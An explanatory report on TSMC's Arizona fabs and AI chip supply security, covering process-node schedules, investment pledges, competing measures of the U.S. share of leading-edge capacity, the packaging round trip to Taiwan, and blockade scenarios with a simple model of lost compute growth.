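# TSMC Arizona and the security of AI chip supply

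## What TSMC makes in Arizona and why AI developers depend on TSMC

TSMC Arizona is a complex of chip factories that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is building in Phoenix. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. Its factories, most of them in Taiwan, make nearly all of the processors that train and run the strongest AI models. China claims Taiwan and has never renounced taking it by force. A blockade or an invasion could stop the supply of new AI chips, and American politicians and executives often present the Phoenix site as insurance against that. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said at a groundbreaking there in December 2026 that the expansion would strengthen national security. Arizona's Senator Ruben Gallego said every new fab (a factory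 that makes chips on silicon wafers) makes the United States less dependent on foreign suppliers.

A fab in Phoenix may not be enough to secure the supply of AI computing power. It might make an older generation of chip than AI developers want, sell most of its output to phone makers, or produce wafers that need further work on another continent.

### How an AI chip comes about

Nvidia and AMD, both based in Santa Clara, California, design graphics processing units (GPUs), the most widely used AI chips. Google designs its own tensor processing units (TPUs) with Broadcom, and Amazon designs a line called Trainium. None of these companies owns a fab. Their engineers design each chip for one process node, TSMC's term for a generation of manufacturing technology. The nodes that matter for Phoenix are, from oldest to newest, N4, N3, N2, A16 and A14. The numbers are only labels. GeekRadar's *TSMC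 breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) points out that A14 does not mean that every feature on the chip measures 1.4 nanometers. Moving a finished design to another foundry means redoing much of the layout and testing it again, so customers tend to stay with TSMC even when its production lines are full.

A fab then builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, using lithography machines that project each pattern with light. This must happen in clean rooms, because a single speck of dust can destroy a chip. New clean rooms take years to build, and *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives this as a main reason output cannot rise as quickly as demand. The finished wafer is then cut into individual processors, or dies. TSMC makes AI chips this way mainly in Taiwan and,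 on one node so far, in Phoenix.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies and can supply data fast enough. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, make nearly all HBM, though Micron does most of its memory manufacturing in Asia. HBM takes up more factory capacity than ordinary memory. According to CNAS, it requires three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte.

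Advanced packaging joins the processor dies to the HBM. In TSMC's main method, Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), the dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a shared base that carries signals between them. Nearly every major AI chip goes through CoWoS, and TSMC's lines for it are in Taiwan. Wafers made in Phoenix therefore still need packaging before they become working AI chips. Contract manufacturers, chiefly the Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, then mount the packaged chips on boards and build them into servers at plants in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States. Those servers also contain central processors and networking chips, many of which draw on the same limited supply of advanced wafers.

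### The Phoenix site, fab by fab

Only the first of TSMC's Phoenix fabs is making chips. TSMC says this fab began high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024 and that its yield, the share of dies that work, is comparable to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan.

| Fab | Node | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | Building complete, equipment going in; production due in the second half of 2027 |
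| Third | N2 and A16 | Under construction; production due by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16 | Early construction since spring 2026 |
| Fifth | Newer than A16 | Ground broken on December 4, 2026; no production date |
| Sixth | Newer than A16 | Planned |

The nodes for the last three come from a report by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, on remarks by C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive. TSMC has since named A14 among the technologies it will bring to Phoenix, without saying when.

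The first fab's customers include Apple, Nvidia and AMD. Apple's executive chair, Tim Cook, called Apple the site's first and largest customer, and GeekRadar reports Apple's figure of more than 100 million Arizona-made chips in 2026 for iPhones, iPads, watches and other products. AI processors came later. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground 1.4nm Taichung Fab on Nov. 5* (2025) mentions the first Arizona wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, which Nvidia and TSMC had just celebrated. AMD has validated a generation of its EPYC server processors there. Apple's figure is not enough to work out how much of the fab's capacity is left for AI, because a wafer holds hundreds of phone-sized chips but only a few dozen of the largest AI dies.

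The second fab's schedule is a good guide to how far to trust the later dates. TSMC (2022) scheduled the fab's 3-nanometer production for 2026. By the time the federal government had settled its subsidy for the site, NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the subsidy program, gave the date as 2028. In January 2026 Wei moved it up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for speed, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October Wei narrowed that to the third quarter of 2027, as 张 reports in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language transcript of TSMC's earnings call. The schedule thus slipped by two years, then recovered some of that time once demand was strong enough. TSMC finished the building in 2025. The two years between then and production are for installing equipment, the slow work of getting the line to produce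 usable chips consistently, and each customer's tests of its own designs on that line.

TSMC's Phoenix fabs are also well behind its fabs in Taiwan. TSMC began making N3 chips in volume in Taiwan at the end of 2022, nearly five years before the Arizona date. N2 entered volume production in Taiwan in the fourth quarter of 2025 and is due to reach Arizona by the end of the decade. By then, TSMC expects to have been making chips on the newer A14 process in volume since 2028.

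### From $12 billion to $265 billion

TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 and planned to spend $12 billion there. The planned investment rose to about $40 billion in December 2022, when the company added a second fab, and to more than $65 billion when it added a third. The CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, helped pay for those three fabs. NIST lists a grant of $6.6 billion, about a tenth of the cost TSMC then expected, and up to $5 billion in loans.

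TSMC (2025) announced another $100 billion in March of that year for three more fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, bringing the total to $165 billion. A further $100 billion followed on July 16, 2026. NIST attributed this increase to the trade and investment deal that the United States and Taiwan had announced in January, and put the new total at $265 billion for 12 facilities.

At the December groundbreaking, Wei spoke of an additional $100 billion, and President Trump told the audience that the total was now $365 billion. Within hours, a TSMC spokesperson said that Wei had meant the $100 billion announced in July and that "TSMC's official investment in Arizona remains US$265 billion", according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026). The White House stood by $365 billion when Reuters asked, and repeated it in a release the next day.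 TSMC's figure is the one to use because TSMC would have to spend the money.

TSMC's $265 billion plan for Arizona has no end date. When an analyst asked for a timetable on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei answered that the schedule "will depend on the market situation". TSMC's worldwide capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, so the Arizona plan equals more than four years of the company's capital spending at that rate.

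The number of fabs is also uncertain. TSMC describes six wafer fabs, two packaging plants and a research center as underway, with "several more" wafer fabs and further packaging plants to come. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) puts the total at ten wafer fabs and two packaging plants. But Wei, who spoke in July of "four or more" additional fabs, agreed when the analyst asked whether that number included packaging. Some of the last four may well be packaging plants, so a forecast of Arizona's wafer output that assumes ten fabs could be too high.

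### From the laboratory to the node

The leading American AI developers do not all use the same chips. OpenAI, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) rely chiefly on Nvidia's GPUs, though OpenAI and Meta also buy from AMD and have their own chip projects. Google trains its models on TPUs. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs. The market therefore looks fairly diversified, and a developer unhappy with Nvidia's prices has alternatives.

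Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all have TSMC make their main AI processors, so a developer that switches from GPUs to Google's TPUs still depends on TSMC. Developers also largely depend on TSMC for central processors, and they need more of these to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer. Wei told investors in July that whichever processor architecture wins that business, the companies behind it "are almost all TSMC's customers".

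Which AI chips Phoenix can make depends on the process node its fabs run. The first Arizona fab runs TSMC's N4-class technology, versions of which are used for Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and its successor, Blackwell. The newest chips use a more advanced node. According to CNAS, Nvidia's Vera Rubin and Google's TPUv7 both use N3, and Amazon introduced Trainium3 as its first 3-nanometer AI chip. Phoenix cannot make the processor for any of these three until the second fab starts up in 2027. It can make Blackwell, which is still capable and widely used, but frontier laboratories are placing their new orders for chips one node ahead of Arizona's.

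### How short the supply is

If TSMC had idle lines, dependence on it would matter less in ordinary times. It has none to speak of. CNAS found that the 3-nanometer lines ran at around 70 percent of capacity in early 2025 and have been near or even above 100 percent since late that year. TSMC gets past 100 percent by pushing machines beyond their planned output, partly by putting off maintenance. Customers have booked the company's 2-nanometer capacity through 2028. The fourth Arizona fab had sold out, on CNAS's account of May 2026, before anyone had broken ground. (TSMC had said in April that the initial stages of construction had begun, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The two accounts may differ only over what counts as breaking ground, and in either case the fab was years away from making a chip.)

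The effects reach the largest buyers. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked TSMC for more capacity and received none, and Google reportedly could not build as many TPUs as planned for 2026. In March 2026, with regulatory uncertainty holding up H200 sales to China, Nvidia shifted its TSMC capacity from that chip to Vera Rubin. The H200 is an N4-class chip and Vera Rubin is an N3 chip, but TSMC has been converting 5-nanometer equipment in Taiwan, from the same family as N4, to 3-nanometer work, which would explain why the two chips compete for capacity.

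TSMC's own caution helped cause the 2026 shortage. The company spent less on new plant in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the rush for AI chips. A fab takes two to four years to build, so those spending decisions limited supply in 2026. Wei has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real, and TSMC reserves capacity for steady customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

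Much of this evidence comes from executives' statements and press reports about private negotiations. A foundry's chief executive has an incentive to advertise full order books, and CNAS uses the shortage to argue for tighter limits on exports to China. TSMC's later spending is harder to dismiss as salesmanship. The company does not normally add capacity to a node that has reached its target, but in October 2026 Wei announced another 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, in addition to three already planned in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. He also expected N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. This expansion should ease the processor shortage. The memory shortage may last longer, and the head of SK Hynix has said it could continue until 2030.

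Full order books give TSMC a commercial reason to build in Phoenix, which subsidies and political pressure alone might not. They also mean that the new fabs will open with their output already promised to customers, leaving little or no spare capacity.

### Alternatives to TSMC

Two other companies can make chips near the leading edge. Intel does so in the United States, including in the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, using a process called 18A. TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) relayed reports in July that Intel was bringing 80 to 90 percent of production of the main processor tiles for Nova Lake, an upcoming Intel product, back into its own fabs. This is decent evidence that 18A works in high-volume production, but weaker evidence that Nvidia or Google could use it, because Intel would be making its own design and large AI dies are harder to produce without defects than small tiles.

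Samsung runs a foundry alongside its memory business and has been building a fab in Taylor, Texas. Musk said in 2025 that Samsung would make a future AI chip there for his car company, Tesla. So at least one serious AI customer plans to use a foundry other than TSMC, though it is not a frontier laboratory. An analyst on TSMC's July call described Samsung and Intel as a growing threat, Samsung because of its memory profits and Intel because of Washington's support. According to the trade site SemiWiki, N3, the node that matters most at present, has "ZERO competition" among foundries that take outside customers. That is one enthusiast's judgment, but the designers of Vera Rubin, TPUv7 and Trainium3 all chose N3.

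Musk also plans to build his own fabs, under the name Terafab. A newcomer would be unlikely to succeed. Wei estimates that it takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, build the capacity and reach volume production, and TSMC starts with decades of experience. By October 2026, Terafab had begun to look less like a rival. TSMC was in talks about using its capacity, and Wei told analysts on a call that several forms of cooperation were possible as long as TSMC operated the fabs, according to 张. Supply chain sources cited in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) thought the call showed TSMC becoming more open about the bargaining power its lead gives it. If the talks succeed on Wei's terms, Terafab would add to American capacity without giving AI developers a second manufacturer.

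## How to measure the American share of leading-edge capacity

Published figures for the American share of advanced chipmaking range from 2.3 percent to about 30 percent, mostly because analysts count different things. One counts every chip below 7 nanometers, and another counts only N2 and newer. Some measure wafers and others revenue, and some include fabs that will not open for years. Analysts can also count a Taiwanese-owned fab in Phoenix as either American or Taiwanese.

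### The published figures

The best-known figure is that Taiwanese firms account for over 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open*. Pollard and Brown (2026) estimate Phoenix's share of the world's advanced wafer output at 2.3 percent in 2026 in *Taiwan Strikes Deal to Restore Chip Manufacturing to Arizona*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation.

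The forecasts are much higher. TrendForce's *TSMC Expands US Investment to US$165 Billion* (2025) projects 22 percent for the United States by 2030. Pollard and Brown also quote 28 percent from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group, without giving a year. That number appears to come from a forecast for 2032 that SIA published with Boston Consulting Group in May 2024. Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary under President Biden, set a goal of about 20 percent by 2030. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's head of investor relations repeated the company's projection that around 30 percent of its capacity at N2 and beyond will be in Arizona once the site is complete.

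| Share | Of what | Cut-off | Date of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% (Taiwanese firms) | Most advanced chips | None given | Early 2026 | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 2.3% (Phoenix) | World wafer output in 2026 | Below 7 nm | May 2026 | Pollard and Brown |
| 20% (United States) | World production by 2030, as a goal | "Leading-edge" logic chips | February 2024 | Raimondo |
| 22% (United States) | World foundry capacity by 2030 | "Advanced", usually 16 nm and newer | March 2025 | TrendForce |
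| 28% (United States) | World capacity in 2032 | Logic chips below 10 nm | May 2024 | SIA, quoted by Pollard and Brown |
| About 30% (Arizona) | TSMC's own capacity once the site is complete | N2 and newer | January 2026 | TSMC |

All six figures predate July 2026, when TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plan. The addition hardly affects the 2.3 percent figure, since it won't lead to any wafer production this year. It could change the forecasts, but TSMC gave no new percentage when it announced the expansion.

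### Where to draw the line

The process node matters most. TSMC calls everything at 7 nanometers and below "advanced". The McKinsey Global Institute reserves "leading-edge" for 3 nanometers and smaller and uses "advanced" for chips between 22 and 65 nanometers. The 4-nanometer N4 line in Phoenix is therefore advanced by TSMC's definition but fits neither of McKinsey's categories.

The share of TSMC's sales that counts as leading-edge depends on which nodes are included. In the third quarter of 2026, according to 张, nodes at 7 nanometers and below accounted for 79 percent of the company's wafer revenue. N3 and N2 together accounted for 41 percent, and N2 alone for 8 percent.

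Pollard and Brown's 2.3 percent makes a good worked example. They put Phoenix's output at up to 24,000 wafers per month, so the world total behind their percentage must be:

24,000 ÷ 0.023 ≈ 1.04 million wafers per month

A total of 1.04 million wafers per month in 2026 fits only a broad definition of "advanced". Pollard and Brown do not name the forecast they used, but it probably came from SEMI, the chip equipment makers' trade association. They cite industry growth of 7 percent a year from 2024 to 2028, the same rate SEMI published in June 2025. SEMI put capacity at 7 nanometers and below at 850,000 wafers per month in 2024 and 1.4 million in 2028, and the 2026 total falls between the two.

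If the cut-off is N3 and newer, none of the 24,000 Phoenix wafers count, and the site's share is zero until its second fab starts production in 2027. If the cut-off is N2, the share stays at zero until about the end of the decade. Zero is the relevant figure for a laboratory ordering Vera Rubin or Trainium3, which are both N3 chips. A buyer of Blackwell GPUs could reasonably count only the 5-nanometer family, which includes N4. The share would then be above 2.3 percent because the total would exclude N7, N3 and N2 capacity.

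Mixing definitions can also create a false trend. Evertiq's *US to hold over 20% of advanced chip capacity by 2030* reports TrendForce's forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity will fall from 71 percent in 2021 to 58 percent by 2030. Comparing today's "over 90 percent" with the 58 percent would make it look as if Taiwan were about to lose a third of its share. On TrendForce's own definition, the share falls 13 points over nine years.

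### Wafers, revenue, buildings and owners

A country's share depends on whether it is measured by revenue or by wafer count, because a wafer on a new node sells for much more than one on an old node. Measuring by revenue therefore gives a larger share to whoever runs the newest lines, currently Taiwan. The U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* puts the American share of world wafer fabrication at 37 percent in 1990 and less than 10 percent in 2024. Those percentages include chips made on old nodes for cars and appliances, so they are a poor guide to the American share of AI chips.

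A fab building adds no capacity until its equipment is installed. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that equipment would start going into the third Phoenix fab only in September 2027. A count of fabs could give Phoenix two or three today, although only one has installed capacity. The figure "up to 24,000" is what the line can produce when full, and actual output can be lower.

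Ownership matters especially for the 90 percent figure. The Council on Foreign Relations attributes it to Taiwanese firms, whereas Pollard and Brown give nearly the same number for Taiwan itself. Phoenix wafers count toward a Taiwanese firm's share, so TSMC could move half its production to Arizona without lowering the Council's figure. Location is the better measure for a reader worried about a blockade, and ownership is better for one worried about dependence on a single company. Counted by owner, Phoenix adds nothing to the American share.

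Arizona's share may also no longer approximate TSMC's American share if the company builds elsewhere in the country. 张 reports that Wei said in October that TSMC had begun to evaluate sites outside Arizona, including in Texas. Intel's fabs and Samsung's plant in Taylor already count toward any figure for the United States as a whole.

### How much of Phoenix is left for AI

None of the figures in the table covers AI chips alone, and most of the advanced capacity is used for other products. AI accelerators, the processors that do the heavy computation for AI, made up a high-teens percentage of TSMC's revenue in 2025, while 74 percent of its wafer revenue came from process nodes of 7 nanometers and below. Phones accounted for 29 percent of total revenue.

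TSMC does not publish the split for Phoenix. Apple's figure of more than 100 million Arizona-made chips in 2026 allows a rough guess, and the estimate that follows is the author's own. A standard approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimeters, and A is the area of one die in square millimeters. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Before accounting for defects, the formula gives about 640 dies per wafer for a phone-sized die of 100 mm² and about 64 for a large AI die of 800 mm².

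A line running at 24,000 wafers per month produces 288,000 in a year. At 640 dies per wafer, 100 million Apple chips take about 156,000 wafers, or 54 percent of the line's annual output.

The average size of Apple's dies is the weakest assumption. GeekRadar notes that Apple's total covers several product families, that one device can contain more than one of these chips, and that Apple has not tied the number to any particular iPhone processor. If the average die were 50 mm², Apple would need only about a quarter of the line. At 120 mm², it would need about two thirds. If one die in five were defective, Apple's share would rise from 54 percent to 68 percent. The share would also be higher if the line ran below 24,000 wafers per month for part of 2026, because the same chips would take up more of its output.

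On the central estimate, about 132,000 wafers a year remain for everyone else. If all of them carried 800 mm² AI dies, they would yield about 8.4 million dies before defects. The number of GPUs would be less than half that, because Nvidia's main Blackwell GPUs use two large dies each and many large dies fail. AMD's server processors also use some of the wafers. Phoenix could still supply a useful number of AI chips, but its 2.3 percent share of advanced wafers does not mean it makes the same share of the world's AI chips.

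### What the forecasts assume

Even if the world total stayed at 1.04 million wafers per month, a 22 percent share would be about 230,000, nearly ten times the capacity of the present Phoenix line. TrendForce's wider definition of "advanced" makes the total larger, though it also includes more existing American capacity.

Some of TrendForce's assumptions are now out of date. Evertiq reports that in March 2025 TrendForce expected the second and third Phoenix fabs to start production between 2026 and 2028, and the next three only after 2030. The third fab is now due at the end of the decade, which lowers the likely American share in 2030. TSMC has started building the fourth fab, which might raise the share if production begins in time. The extra $100 billion from July 2026 still has no schedule and probably has little effect on the 2030 share.

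TSMC has given no date for its 30 percent figure. When an analyst on the January call asked when Arizona would reach 20 or 30 percent, Wei answered that TSMC was speeding up in both Arizona and Taiwan and added that "we increased most of the capacity in Taiwan, no doubt about it". The figure is also a share of TSMC's own capacity, not the world's, so it cannot be compared directly with TrendForce's 22 percent.

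The latest construction plans suggest that Arizona will struggle to reach 30 percent quickly. According to 张, TSMC intends to build 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. The foreign fabs would make up 28 to 32 percent of the new buildings, and Arizona's share would be smaller because at least one of them is in Japan. This measure is crude, since fabs differ in size and packaging plants make no wafers, but it is the only available measure that postdates the July expansion. It gives no reason to think that the new money has raised Arizona's eventual share, because Taiwan's capacity is growing too.

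Fab construction is also faert in Taiwan. The McKinsey Global Institute finds that fabs there and in mainland China usually begin production 12 to 16 months after construction starts, excluding design and permits, while American and European projects typically need 24 months. Its cost model uses a much older 28-nanometer process, and leading-edge fabs take longer everywhere. Still, if demand keeps rising, TSMC can add capacity sooner in Taiwan than in Phoenix, and each addition in Taiwan lowers the American share for a while.

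### The January 2026 agreement and the 40 percent aim

Washington has tried to raise the American share through trade policy. On January 15, 2026, the United States and Taiwan signed an agreement under which Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American production of chips, energy and AI. Taiwan's government will also guarantee credit to help its companies invest. The U.S. Department of Commerce describes these guarantees as "at least" $250 billion, but Taiwan's Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who presented the deal for Taipei, said "up to" $250 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *Scholars, firms upbeat about Taiwan semiconductor sector despite opposition concerns* (2026).

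The United States uses tariff relief to press Taiwanese chip companies to build in America. It capped its general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15 percent, but chips fall under Section 232, a law that lets the president tax imports on national security grounds. While a Taiwanese company is building new American capacity, it may import up to 2.5 times that planned capacity free of Section 232 duty, and it pays a reduced rate on imports above that quota. Once the project is complete, the duty-free quota drops to 1.5 times the new capacity.

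A company building fabs for 100,000 wafers per month could import the equivalent of 250,000 duty-free during construction and 150,000 afterwards. If it then sold all the new fabs' output in the United States, it would need to make at least 40 percent of its American supply in those fabs to avoid the duty entirely. The drop from 2.5 to 1.5 times capacity also gives a company a reason to start another project as soon as it finishes one. As of January, the two governments had not settled the final rates and quotas, so the strength of these incentives was still uncertain.

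The $250 billion does not translate directly into a share of capacity. Focus Taiwan reported that, when the deal was signed, it was unclear whether the sum included the $165 billion TSMC had already pledged. Each dollar also buys less capacity at more advanced nodes. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told investors that the same monthly capacity costs substantially more to build at N2 than at N3, and will cost even more at A14.

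Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has nonetheless set a target of bringing 40 percent of Taiwan's semiconductor supply chain to the United States. A supply chain includes chemicals, packaging and equipment as well as fabs, so the target is not a forecast of wafer capacity, and readers can't check it against the table above without first deciding what to count. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Cheng called the goal unrealistic. Lien Hsien-ming, who heads a Taiwanese economic research institute, doubted that TSMC could even complete $250 billion of investment before President Trump's term ends in 2029.

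If the 40 percent does mean fab capacity, current plans support Cheng. A split of 40 to 60 would need about nine American fabs for the 13 that TSMC is planning in Taiwan, but the company plans only five or six in all foreign countries over the next few years. That calculation also leaves out the many fabs already running in Taiwan. Asked about fears that the deal would hollow out Taiwan's industry, Riley Walters of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Focus Taiwan that many of the American projects are meant for future demand and will not replace what Taiwan has.

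### Taiwan's hold on the newest nodes

Taipei also wants to keep the newest technology at home, partly because many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips helps protect the island. Cheng said in 2026 that the "most advanced R&D and manufacturing processes must be carried out first in Taiwan". The statement doesn't specify how much later they could be carried out abroad. In late 2025, Taiwanese officials had described a stricter version, known as N-2, that would require fabs abroad to stay two generations behind.

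Whether Arizona's schedule satisfies N-2 depends on whether officials count A16 as a separate generation from N2. Taiwan should be making both when N3 production starts in Phoenix in 2027. If A16 is separate, N3 will be two generations behind, but TSMC treats A16 as part of the N2 family, which would put N3 only one behind. A strict reading of N-2 could therefore delay the Arizona fabs, while Cheng's wording would allow the present schedule.

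TSMC has commercial reasons to start new processes in Taiwan anyway. Wei told analysts in January that expansion there goes well because the sites are close by, and a new process needs constant attention from the engineers who developed it. AMD's plans follow this order, with Taiwan first and Phoenix later. GeekRadar reports that the company already sells its sixth-generation EPYC server processors and intends to make them on Phoenix's 2-nanometer line, but has not announced when.

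The lag will probably continue into the next decade. TSMC plans volume production of A13 and A12, two refinements of A14, in 2029, about when Phoenix should be starting on N2 and A16. If "leading edge" means only the newest node in production, Arizona's share will stay at zero as long as TSMC introduces each node in Taiwan first, however many fabs it builds in Arizona. With a fixed cut-off such as N2 and newer, the share can rise toward TSMC's 30 percent while Phoenix remains a generation behind.

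## How to test what Arizona would supply in a Taiwan crisis

In a Taiwan contingency (a Chinese quarantine, blockade or invasion of the island), the useful number is how many finished AI chips Phoenix could deliver while Taiwan delivered few or none. Capacity shares don't measure this because they describe normal trade. The number depends on what China does, what the Phoenix line needs from Taiwan, and where its wafers can be packaged. Any estimate also has to allow for the chips that data centers already own, which would keep running.

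### Choose the scenario first

| Scenario | What China does | Likely effect on Taiwan's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Coast guard stops and searches ships, in the name of law enforcement | Fabs run while fuel lasts; finished chips may still leave by air |
| Blockade | Armed forces keep ships out | Fabs stop when electricity runs short |
| Invasion | Troops land on the island | Supply stops, possibly for years |

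The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, studied the middle of this range in 26 war games. *Lights Out?* (2025), by Cancian and two co-authors, sets the crisis in 2028 and follows it week by week for up to 20 weeks. The designers fixed how far each side would escalate in 21 games, from boarding ships to striking the Chinese mainland and American bases, and let the players decide in the other five. Models calculated which merchant ships would sail, how many would get through, and how their cargo would affect Taiwan's electricity and economy.

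Fuel mattered most in the games. Taiwan meets only 4.2 percent of its energy needs itself, and gas and coal generate 83 percent of its electricity, according to CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan's Unique Energy Security Challenge*. In spring 2026 the island held about 12 days of liquefied natural gas and 40 days of coal. In the games, gas ran out in about 10 days. Without resupply, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted 20 weeks.

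The designers also calculated what would happen if no ship got through. Electricity fell to 20 percent of normal in week nine, which CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) describes as enough only for emergency services. Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) reports that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at that level.

American help changed the results. Without American forces, Taiwan could defeat a coast guard operation, but when China used submarines and mines, they destroyed 40 percent of inbound ships. In one game with American escorts, electricity dropped to 35 percent of normal and recovered fully within the 20 weeks, but more than 100 merchant ships were lost.

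TSMC uses about 9 percent of Taiwan's electricity, so we can roughly estimate how a power shortage would affect its chip production. With the grid at 20 percent of normal, running TSMC's fabs at full power would take 45 percent of the remaining electricity. A government is unlikely to allow that while hospitals are short of power. With the grid at half of normal, the fabs would need 18 percent. An exercise by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, projected that the grid would fall to half of normal if China cut off nearly all gas imports. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the foundation's report projected that Taipei would have to choose between supplying civilian services and chipmakers. TSMC might therefore keep partly running under a quarantine, but it would not under a tight blockade.

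The games don't measure how likely any of this is, and they stop at 20 weeks, so they are weak evidence about a crisis that lasts a year. But they suggest that a war could reduce chip output outside Taiwan too. Two of the free-play games escalated into general wars in which Chinese missiles struck Japan, where TSMC plans an N3 fab.

### What Phoenix could still make

If a crisis began now, Phoenix could make only N4 wafers, including those for Blackwell. In 2028, the year of the games, an N3 line there should also be in its first full year of production.

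The N4 process is mature, and a trained crew could probably run it for some time without help from Taiwan. Newer nodes need closer support from TSMC's researchers in Taiwan. If that support ended before TSMC had moved N2 to Arizona, the Phoenix fabs would probably stay at N3 for years.

Spare parts and repair crews could be a more immediate problem. CSIS's *Silicon Island*, a brief by William Reinsch and Jack Whitney, explains that fabs in Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park lose less time to breakdowns because parts and service staff are close by. Phoenix has a smaller network of suppliers and service staff. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that TSMC has named equipment maintenance and a shortage of skilled workers among its difficulties in Arizona.

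Chemicals and gases are harder to judge from outside. When war in the Middle East threatened supplies, TSMC told investors on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it buys helium, hydrogen and specialty chemicals from several regions and keeps safety stocks. That is reassuring about a shortage in the Gulf but tells us little about a blockade of Taiwan, when Phoenix could not draw on stocks held there. A proper test would establish how many weeks of each input Phoenix keeps on site, which inputs have a second supplier outside Taiwan, and where its photomasks, the plates that carry a chip's pattern into the lithography machine, are made. Phoenix can repeat an existing design with masks it already has, but a new design needs new masks. If those come from Taiwan, a blockade would limit Phoenix to the designs it already has masks for.

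Memory is another constraint. Most HBM comes from South Korea, so it would need a safe route across the Pacific. Some customers also use TSMC's N3 process for HBM base dies, the logic layer at the bottom of each memory stack. Losing Taiwan could reduce the supply of the newest memory even if every Korean memory plant kept working.

### The packaging round trip

AI wafers made in Phoenix still have to cross the Pacific for packaging. As of December 2026, the two plants that should end this round trip are unfinished.

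TSMC is building a packaging plant in Arizona. Chief executive C.C. Wei said in January 2026 that the company was applying for a permit, according to Focus Taiwan, and early construction began later that year. GeekRadar reports that TSMC's December announcement gave no date for the first output and did not specify which chips the plant would package.

Amkor, a packaging contractor based in Arizona, is building the other plant in Peoria, northwest of Phoenix. When it broke ground in October 2025, it planned to finish the first building in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028. TSMC agreed in 2024 to buy packaging from Amkor there, and the companies named CoWoS among the methods they might use. Amkor has said that Apple will be the plant's first and largest customer, so AI chips may have to wait for capacity.

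No public figure shows how much of Phoenix's output goes to Taiwan for packaging. The share is probably close to 100 percent for AI processors that need CoWoS. Apple's phone chips use simpler packaging, which may be done elsewhere.

The scarcest component sets the limit on finished chips:

finished AI chips ≤ the smallest of (processor sets, packaging slots, HBM sets)

If a blockade closed the route to Taiwan this month, the United States would have almost no capacity to package these chips, so Phoenix could supply almost no finished AI chips, whatever its share of wafers. Intel's advanced packaging in New Mexico and Amkor's in South Korea are emergency options, but Nvidia would have to adapt a chip designed for CoWoS to another line and test it, which would probably take many months. Phoenix could store its wafers in the meantime.

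A quarantine would be gentler. If cargo planes kept flying and TSMC's packaging lines had power, the round trip could continue.

### What a lost year would cost

If supply were cut, laboratories could keep training and running models on the chips they already had, but they would lose the growth that new chips provide. CNAS estimates that AI computing production is more than tripling each year.

A simple example shows how much growth is at stake. Suppose production exactly triples each year, and call last year's output 1 unit. The year before produced a third of a unit, the year before that a ninth, and so on, so everything made so far comes to:

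1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ... = 1.5 units

Next year's planned output is 3 units, which would bring the total stock to 4.5. If production stops completely for that year, AI developers still have 1.5 of the expected 4.5 units, or 33 percent. If Arizona supplies a share *a* of the planned output, then:

share of expected stock = (1.5 + 3*a*) ÷ 4.5 = 1/3 + 2*a*/3

Each percentage point that Arizona supplies thus saves two thirds of a point of the expected stock.

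| Arizona's share of planned output | Stock after one lost year | Stock after two lost years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% of plan | 11% of plan |
| 5% | 37% | 16% |
| 22% | 48% | 31% |

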